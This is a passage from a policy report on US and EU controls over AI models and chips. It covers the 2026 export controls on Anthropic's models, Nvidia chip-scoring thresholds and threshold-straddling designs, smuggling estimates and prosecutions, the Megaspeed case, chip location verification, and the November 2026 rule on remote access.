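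RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that the White House was worried about China gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic already did not offer its models in China, so the only Chinese users the letter could affect were those who had hidden their location or were working abroad. Most of the people it cut off had no connection with China.

The department began easing the controls on 26 June, when it sent a second letter allowing selected American organisations to use Mythos again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government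 earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research.

### Who felt it

Other American developers quickly learned from this. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The centre is a progressive think tank critical of Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a group on the right, reaches much the same conclusion. Kessler came close to confirming it when he told the committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if companies ignore the framework (S&P Global, 2026).

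BIS was much less active against foreign organisations. As of July 2026, it had added none to the Entity List, its main blacklist of foreign organisations, since October 2025. This was the longest gap since 2008, according to a CSIS count cited by S&P Global. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* quotes Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, as saying that the same office that restricted Fable and Mythos had a "permissive policy" on selling advanced chips to China.

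The strongest domestic power the government has used on AI models thus restricted an American company and its customers. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that limits of this kind could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win foreign markets. Nineteen days is too short for such effects to appear in sales figures, but foreign customers learned that Washington can switch off an American model overnight, which it can't do to a Chinese model they have downloaded.

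### Money

American law can also affect foreign programmes by restricting the Americans who deal with them. In August 2023 Biden used the emergency powers act to limit American investment in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum technology, and the Treasury's detailed rules took effect in January 2025. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that trains any model with more than 10^25 operations. If a company's largest model used between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, they may invest but must notify the Treasury. By the estimate above, training V3 would have been enough to make investments in DeepSeek subject to notification.

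Congress wrote investment limits into a statute in December 2025, so a new president can't simply revoke them. Congress also extended the limits to other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and gave the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations.

The limits on American investment probably cost China little money, because state-linked investors already dominated its private equity market. The 2023 order was also meant to deny Chinese companies the advice, contacts and prestige that come with American investors, which are harder for a ministry to replace than money. But the Treasury's rules exempt shares traded on a stock exchange, so Americans can buy into Chinese developers as more of them go public.

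### Markets

The European Union has leverage over foreign companies because they want European customers. Its AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based and even if the model is free. The developer must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", in which case the developer must also test it, secure it and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output for use in the EU.

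This gives Europe influence over a Chinese company in proportion to what the company would lose by leaving. Italy's data-protection authority tested that influence in January 2025, when it asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, though anyone in Italy could still download the weights. But a year later, Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after DeepSeek agreed to warn users more clearly that its chatbot can make things up.

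Concessions like that concern how a product behaves toward European users. A Chinese ministry that runs the same model on its own servers in Beijing isn't selling anything in Europe, so the Act doesn't apply to it.

### The military gap

Even inside Europe, the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether an army or a private contractor builds them. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so its legislators had little room to regulate these systems. A company that later sells a military system for civilian use must then comply with the Act.

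This leaves out most of what makes foreign state programmes worrying, including targeting software, drone guidance and battlefield planning. China's Interim Measures have the same gap. If the EU asked China to put the PLA's AI under civilian regulation, it would be asking for something it does not require of its members' armies. In the United States, the main rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite on its own.

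### Why domestic rules still matter

The strongest argument for using domestic rules against foreign state programmes is that they could help prevent theft. A spy who copied a frontier model's weights would get the trained model without needing the chips that produced it, and no chip rule could undo the loss. The weights of the leading closed models are mostly on American companies' servers, where American law applies. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, listed 38 distinct ways to steal model weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building.

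Criminal law already covers the theft of AI trade secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files on Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies.

Measures to prevent the theft of model weights are less developed. Biden's order required companies to describe how they protected their weights but set no minimum standard. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs defence and intelligence agencies to work with companies on securing data centres and advanced AI. A binding security standard for frontier weights would do more to slow a foreign programme than most of the measures in this section, because it would block the cheapest way to get a frontier model, which is to steal one.

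The claim that domestic rules set an example for other countries is weaker. China's rules on generative AI took effect two months before Biden signed his order, so Beijing did not need an American model. Anthropic hopes that its arrangement with the US government will offer the beginnings of a template for global coordination, but other governments are not allowed to read the framework, so they can't imitate it.

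Domestic rules also produce information that a government could trade. The January 2024 survey covered American developers' planned models, how they guarded the weights and what dangerous abilities they had found in tests. US officials could offer some of this in return for similar information about Chinese labs, but only if the president decided that withholding it would harm national defence. Otherwise, the Defense Production Act keeps the answers confidential. Beijing would need to collect more information before it could reciprocate, because the filings its regulators receive deal mainly with what public chatbots say.

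## How the controls on AI chips work

Whether Nvidia needs a licence to export an AI chip depends on the chip, its destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS judges the chip mostly by a speed score, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that score just below the limit.

### Following one order

Suppose a data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur orders 1,000 H100s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan to Nvidia's design. Nvidia first classifies the product. BIS gives each type of controlled item a code, and AI processors come under 3A090. Paragraph (a) of that entry covers the most powerful processors, (b) a range of weaker ones, and (c) high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. The H100 comes under (a).

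Nvidia then looks up the destination. Exporters need a licence to send such chips to China, Russia and other countries that BIS groups together on grounds such as national security, missile proliferation and arms embargoes. Since 19 November 2026 they have also needed one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the newest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS added these five because of the risk of diversion, which means moving a lawfully exported chip to a country or user barred from receiving it. Exporters don't need a licence to sell to companies with American headquarters in these five countries if they report the sales.

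Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the buyer's ownership as well as its location. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. BIS restated this rule in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. If the Kuala Lumpur company belongs to a Chinese group, Nvidia would need a licence even to deliver the chips to London. Nvidia must also check the buyer against the Entity List and the rules on military users.

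An otherwise acceptable buyer may want the chips for an unacceptable purpose, such as developing weapons or, since November 2026, renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters are responsible for what they know, and the regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking what the chips are for.

If any of these checks shows that a licence is needed, Nvidia applies to BIS, which consults the defence, state and energy departments. The chance of approval depends largely on a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve. In a "case-by-case" review, they don't start out inclined to refuse. In January 2026 BIS moved chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review for buyers in China, on conditions set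 out in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a licensed H100 shipped to Shanghai than to its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

### Binding a factory in Taiwan

BIS uses the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over chips that never enter the United States, such as an H100 shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. Under the rule, a foreign-made item is subject to American export rules if it is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. TSMC's advanced AI chips meet this condition because its plants use machines from the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and its customers design the chips with American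 software.

The rule has several versions, which also specify the kind of product and its destination or recipient. The version for advanced AI chips applies to shipments anywhere in the world. It brings a sale under American rules without banning it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), so an exporter has to go through the steps above as if the chips were made in the United States.

BIS first aimed the rule at a particular company in 2020, to cut off Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers, that September. In October 2022 BIS used the method it had developed for Huawei against other Chinese organisations working on advanced computing, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

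TSMC complies because it couldn't run its plants for long without American parts, software and maintenance, and BIS could stop all three. Taiwan's government also cooperates, and put Huawei on its own control list in June 2025. The US meets more resistance elsewhere. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US rules and lead to fines or prison, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the measure might be breaking Chinese law.

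A factory that makes chips to a customer's design may not know how fast the finished product will be or who will end up with it. Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that a chip made with roughly the last decade's manufacturing processes is a restricted data-centre processor unless the factory can show otherwise. It made this change after TSMC had unknowingly made parts for Huawei's AI processors.

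The factory can rely on a statement from a BIS-approved designer. It can also estimate the number of transistors, the tiny switches on the chip. A finished chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors passes, provided the factory packages it outside China or an approved company packages it. The H100 has 80 billion. In November 2026 BIS narrowed these options for designers in countries that need a licence to buy advanced chips.

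### The Entity List

The Entity List restricts organisations by name. Exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation the goods specified in its entry. These are usually all goods subject to American export rules, including ordinary items that unlisted organisations in the same country can buy without a licence. A committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote.

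Listing a buyer may not stop a foreign factory from supplying it, because a chip made abroad that scores below the limits can fall outside American rules altogether. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deals with this by marking some entries on the list with a footnote that triggers a broader foreign direct product rule. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave this footnote to 28 Chinese organisations, including national supercomputing centres. For these organisations, the rule also covers much weaker chips.

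The list works by name, so a subsidiary with a different name counts as a different organisation. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the change that November during a trade truce with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The gap matters little for the best AI chips, since every Chinese buyer needs a licence for those, but it matters more for components and weaker chips.

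### Scoring a chip

The formulas and limits for AI processors are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

Performance density = TPP ÷ (die area in square millimetres)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Data sheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, the score is therefore the speed on the data sheet multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length stops a maker from changing the score just by quoting the speed for a different length. If the scores for different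 lengths still differ, the highest one counts. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits.

A data-centre chip is restricted if it fits any row of this table:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| (a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| (b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| (b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

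For some chips under paragraph (b), exporters can notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a full licence. Neither paragraph covers chips that score below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scores about 5,280, so the company made a slower version for China, the 4090 D, which scores about 4,710.

The density test is meant to stop designers from avoiding the controls by dividing one powerful processor into several small ones. If Nvidia cut an H100 into eight equal parts, each would score only 1,978 but would still need a licence, because its density would remain 19.4, the same as the whole chip's. Ten parts would score 1,582 each and would not need one, though linking ten chips takes extra time and power.

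### Six chips against the limits

The table below applies the formulas to six Nvidia chips. The speeds for the H20, L20 and L2 come from Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*, and the others from Nvidia's data sheets.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
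| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 |
| L2 | 96.5 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 |

A chip's advertised speed can be higher than the speed BIS counts. Nvidia's page for the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, lists 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. That figure assumes "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many of the zeros. BIS counts only "dense" arithmetic, which halves the speed to about 989 trillion and gives the H200 a score of about 15,800. The case-by-case policy of January 2026 applies only to chips that score below 21,000, so using the sparse figure, which gives a score of 31,664, would wrongly exclude the H200.

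The A800 is an A100 with slower connections. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia kept the A100's computing speed but cut its main link from 600 to 400 GB/s. It did the same to the H100, whose link ran at 900 GB/s, to make the H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes these export models as basically identical to the originals apart from such cuts.

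Slow links hamper training because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging results. But engineers can arrange the work so that chips calculate while they wait for data. DeepSeek trained V3 this way on 2,048 H800s. When BIS dropped the link test in October 2023, the A800's score of 4,992 was enough to restrict it.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits. It uses the same die as the H100 with most of the arithmetic units switched off, which gives it a performance score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. The disabled units also help it pass the density test, because BIS divides the score by the area of the whole die. On a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same score would have given a density above 3.2 and brought the chip under the controls. The H20 passed both tests, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence.

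Nvidia released two other chips with the H20, and each stays below a different limit. The L20's density is just below 3.2, and the L2's score is 56 points below 1,600. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* describes Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

### What the score leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip does arithmetic but not how fast it reads memory, which often determines how quickly it can run a finished language model. The model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the weights from memory. The H20's memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, so reading a model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only about half a millisecond. The H100 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast, but its memory delivers only 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it needs about 21 milliseconds per token.

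In this example, the H20 is about a fifth faster than the H100, even though its score is less than a sixth as high. SemiAnalysis similarly put the H20 more than 20% ahead of the H100 at running language models.

The H20 loses its lead when a chip serves many people at once. The chip can then read each weight once and use it for every request, so the amount of arithmetic grows much faster than the amount of data read. In the same simplified example, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous requests on the H20 and about 300 on the H100. Long conversations make memory speed matter more again, because the chip also has to reread its stored record of each one. In training, a chip processes many tokens together, so arithmetic matters most and the H20 is much worse than the H100.

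BIS eventually took account of memory separately from TPP. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. The January 2026 policy sets limits of 6,500 gigabytes a second on memory speed and 21,000 on TPP.

### The rules since 2022

Some of these rules also cover memory or manufacturing equipment, and the one from January 2026 loosened the controls.

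| Date | What BIS restricted or changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Sales to China of chips with both a high score and fast links | Nvidia cut the links and sold the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Chips by score and density, whatever their links; more countries; Chinese-owned companies abroad | Nvidia cut the arithmetic and offered the H20, L20 and L2 |
| December 2024 | HBM sold separately; more chipmaking equipment; 140 more names on the Entity List | HBM already packaged with a processor stayed outside the memory limit, so each H20 still took 96 gigabytes of it to China |
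| January 2025 | A licence for advanced chips worldwide (the "AI Diffusion Rule"); the presumption for chip factories | BIS never enforced the worldwide licence and announced in May that it would drop it |
| April 2025 | The H20 and chips with similar memory or links | In July the administration said it would license H20 sales after all |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's level | Exporters could apply to sell China chips with more than six times the H20's score |
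| November 2026 | Large-scale computing services for Chinese companies; exports to five more countries; fewer ways round the factory presumption | Data centres already providing such services have 90 days to get a licence |

The last of these, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Designing to the number

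Because the limits are published, a chip designer can work out exactly how much performance to remove. The company can do this cheaply by disabling parts of a chip it already makes, and the reward is large, as Nvidia's sales to China were about $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Nvidia was offering the A800 about a month after the 2022 rule, and it had samples of the H20 family within weeks of the 2023 rule.

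*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) compares the result to whack-a-mole. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Tencent trained on H20s and released in November 2024. It had some of the best results of its time on several tests. Better training software also gets more out of a chip without changing the chip's score.

Defenders of the limits can reply that the permitted chips are still worse, and the numbers support this for training. Matching one H100's arithmetic takes about 6.7 H20s. Together these draw up to 2,700 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, and the buyer has to connect and house the extra hardware. Tencent showed that a rich company could train a good model this way, but not that it could do so cheaply or at the scale of the largest American runs.

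A fixed limit also gets stricter relative to the best chips as they improve. The H100 scores nearly seven times as much as the H20, and the H100's successor, the B200, scores about fifteen times as much, so the gap widened without a new rule from BIS. But this defence of a fixed limit doesn't work for the A800, which was cut back so little that the 2022 limit barely restricted training. It is also weak for running models, because the H20 could outperform the H100 at that task.

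Officials can also move a limit to suit a product. The January 2026 ceiling of 21,000 is just above the score of AMD's MI325X, about 20,900, and BIS names that chip as an example of what the new policy covers. Tang and Tran see the decision as a sign that Washington still hasn't settled on which kind of containment it wants.

A vaguer standard would give designers no exact limit to design around. But if BIS required a licence for, say, any chip that is "substantially useful" for advanced AI, exporters would have to guess what was legal, and factories and customs officers would have no number to check. BIS used this kind of discretion in April 2025, when it restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the published limits. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* points out that revenue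 from China helps pay for the American industry's research, so losses like this also weaken the lead the controls are meant to protect.

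## How restricted chips are still obtained: smuggling, front companies and rented data centres

Chinese developers have obtained restricted computing power in two main ways. Smugglers take the chips into China, which breaks American law. Companies also install the chips in countries such as Malaysia and rent them to Chinese customers over the internet, which was mostly legal until November 2026.

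### How many chips smugglers have moved

The best-known early estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000. CNAS modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them on. In the other, front companies that run real cloud businesses buy in bulk and pass on some of the chips. CNAS ran the model many times with different guesses about the number of fronts and the size of their orders, using press reports where it could.

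The same team searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers call this data patchy and probably unreliable. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so sellers can advertise.

A newer paper, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates the number of diverted chips in two ways. On the export side, it adds up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, then lowers the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims and raises it to allow for undiscovered cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each. The two totals should roughly agree, since dealers can only sell chips that somebody has diverted. The first came to about 530,000 "H100-equivalents" and the second to about 700,000.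 In this unit, a chip that calculates twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 chips | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The last row would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and about 3% of the world's.

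The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Epoch AI borrowed part of its dealer model from CNAS, and both groups rely heavily on the same few newspaper investigations. Epoch AI's result also depends on a guess about how much smuggling comes to light. Its central guess is 25%, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a detection rate of 10% as at 80%.

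Customs records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Some of the gap may be innocent, because customs agencies often disagree about where goods came from or how to classify them, but it is still large.

### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

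Two alleged schemes account for nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases, and neither has been proven in court.

The larger case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. Federal prosecutors charged several people connected with the company over the sale of $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. Prosecutors say the front company couldn't store or use that many servers, and that brokers moved most of them to China. The indictment specifically places only $510 million worth in China, all from April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

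Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty over its part in a scheme believed to have got 1,776 H100 chips into China. In Florida, prosecutors charged four people over the export of 400 older A100 chips through Janford Realtor, a company that, despite its name, had never dealt in property. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million.

These cases are better evidence of how the trade works than of its size. Gregory Allen of CSIS told a House committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. But industry sources had told him that big H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024. By mid-2024, reporters at The Information had spoken to people in eight separate networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

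Buyers had good reason to pay for restricted chips. According to CNAS, of the 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025 for which the hardware is known, only two used Chinese chips.

### Two million dies from TSMC

Huawei designs its own AI processors, so it needed a front to get them manufactured rather than to buy finished chips. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a die that TSMC had made. The die was traced to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and alerted the US government, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

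Allen wrote for the think tank CSIS in March 2025 that government officials had told it TSMC made more than two million of these dies and Huawei had them all. A 910B contains one such die and does arithmetic about a third as fast as an H100. If Huawei could turn every die into a working processor, together they would provide as much computing power as more than 600,000 H100s. It probably can't, since each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory and some fail during assembly. Even so, deceiving one manufacturer may have given Huawei about as much computing power as all smuggling provided in Epoch AI's median estimate, which covers only finished chips and servers.

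This was also harder to catch than smuggling, because TSMC could lawfully make weaker chips for Sophgo. The case led BIS to adopt its January 2025 presumption about factory-made chips. According to Reuters, TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the other big case on Epoch AI's list. It rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including to Chinese companies. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them are in China.

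Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls. It has opened an internal review of its dealings in Nvidia chips. As of late November 2026, there were no reports of criminal charges against it.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police. Yet BIS did not put the company on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, seventeen months later. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place. BIS listed six other companies at the same time. Alibaba says that one of them, its subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions, has never diverted a restricted chip.

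Much of the delay was political. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but the Commerce Department had not. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that President Trump described this as a disagreement between people who want to be friendly with China and people who want "a blowup". BIS acted only after news reports alleged an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the suspicion groundless.

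The United States has shown the same caution towards companies other than Megaspeed, and has held off blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 others that officials had flagged as security risks, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

### The people doing the checking

BIS is also small for the job. In 2024 it had around 150 criminal investigators, and one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. CNAS compares the likely profits from three smuggling cases reported in the press, about $140 million, with the roughly $55 million a year that BIS had for enforcement. BIS's entire 2025 budget was $191 million, less than half the value of the servers in the Singapore fraud case. The White House asked Congress to raise the budget to $313 million.

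More officers would help, but an inspection shows only what is in the building that day, and smugglers who knew an inspection was coming have passed off other servers as the missing ones. CNAS also proposes paying whistleblowers, which might be the cheapest improvement because a scheme involving thousands of servers depends on many people keeping quiet.

### Asking a chip where it is

Another proposal, the Chip Security Act introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, would require restricted chips to have some means of location verification before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had ended up somewhere other than its intended location.

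The usual design relies on the fact that signals take time to travel. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip took 10 milliseconds:

Greatest distance = 200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

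The chip is almost certainly closer than that, because cables don't run straight and the chip needs time to calculate. A slow connection can only make a chip look farther away than it is, because the reply can't arrive sooner than the speed of the signal allows. A radio link might be faster than fibre, since radio waves travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, but even then the chip can be no more than 1,500 km away.

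How useful this check is depends on where the server is. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is about 1,900 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would not rule out the mainland, because Guangzhou is only about 800 km from there. Checking chips in northern Vietnam would require a server much closer to them and a much faster reply.

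The location check has weaknesses. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could have another computer answer for it. A chip that stops answering may have been smuggled into China, but it may also be broken or on a network its owner has disconnected from the internet for security. The check would miss chips already in China that lack the feature. Still, smugglers now only have to fool an occasional inspector. With the check, they would have to defeat the security of every chip they sold, or accept that BIS would know which chips had stopped answering and who had bought them.

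Nvidia has campaigned against building "kill switches" and back doors into chips, arguing that hackers would find them. Checking a chip's location requires neither, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for customers that does this. Foreign buyers may still dislike their hardware sending data to an American company.

In November 2026, the Senate was still considering a plan to have the Commerce Department track AI chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). BIS may not need to wait for that plan, because existing law allows it to require regular proof of location as a condition of export licences, as CNAS suggests. This became much more useful when BIS started requiring licences for exports to Singapore and Malaysia.

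### Why renting was not exporting

A chip in Malaysia would pass a location check even if everyone using it was in Beijing. An engineer in Beijing can rent a server in Malaysia, send it data and get results back without the chip moving. For years, selling computing capacity in this way also fell outside BIS regulations. The agency reached that conclusion in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

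That was a reasonable answer in 2009, when few people thought of rented computers as a strategic resource. By 2023, it meant that a Chinese company needed a licence to own H100s in Kuala Lumpur but could rent them from a Malaysian company there without one.

iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that also sells to the Chinese military, could not buy Nvidia's A100 chip but could still rent it, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres. That month the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Blackwell was then Nvidia's newest design, and no exporter could legally have sold those chips to Shanghai.

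Nobody outside these companies knows how much computing power they rent. Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate because most of it was legal. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know either unless cloud companies must identify their customers. The "third of China's compute" that Epoch AI attributes to smuggling is therefore a third of the chips inside China, and a smaller share of the computing power Chinese developers can use.

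### Two attempts to close the gap

The Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 15 January as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule extended chip licensing to the whole world, with broad exemptions for 18 close allies. Most other countries could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, not counting chips for data-centre operators that BIS had approved. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. By limiting chip exports to countries such as Malaysia, it would have limited how many chips Chinese companies could rent there.

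Exporters had 120 days to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia had strongly opposed it, as had several governments left off the list of 18. They had a point, because the rule rationed chips to many countries with no record of helping China to deal with a few that had one.

BIS took eighteen months to produce the replacement it had promised. During that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use, according to a Reuters estimate in the AsiaOne report. The delay probably increased Chinese access to computing power more than any smuggling ring did, and this access required no deception.

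The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026. The act would give BIS clear authority to control foreigners' remote use of restricted hardware. It has bipartisan support, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports resistance from industry groups and from foreign governments wary of such a broad power over an international service. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, supports the act, but its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

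### The rule of November 2026

BIS finally issued the rule on 16 November, days after Huang resigned from Nvidia. He returned within two weeks. In its press release, BIS stressed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

The rule controls the supply of chips to companies that rent them out, without declaring the rental itself an export. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran or North Korea. The rule also covers computing power provided to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these countries.

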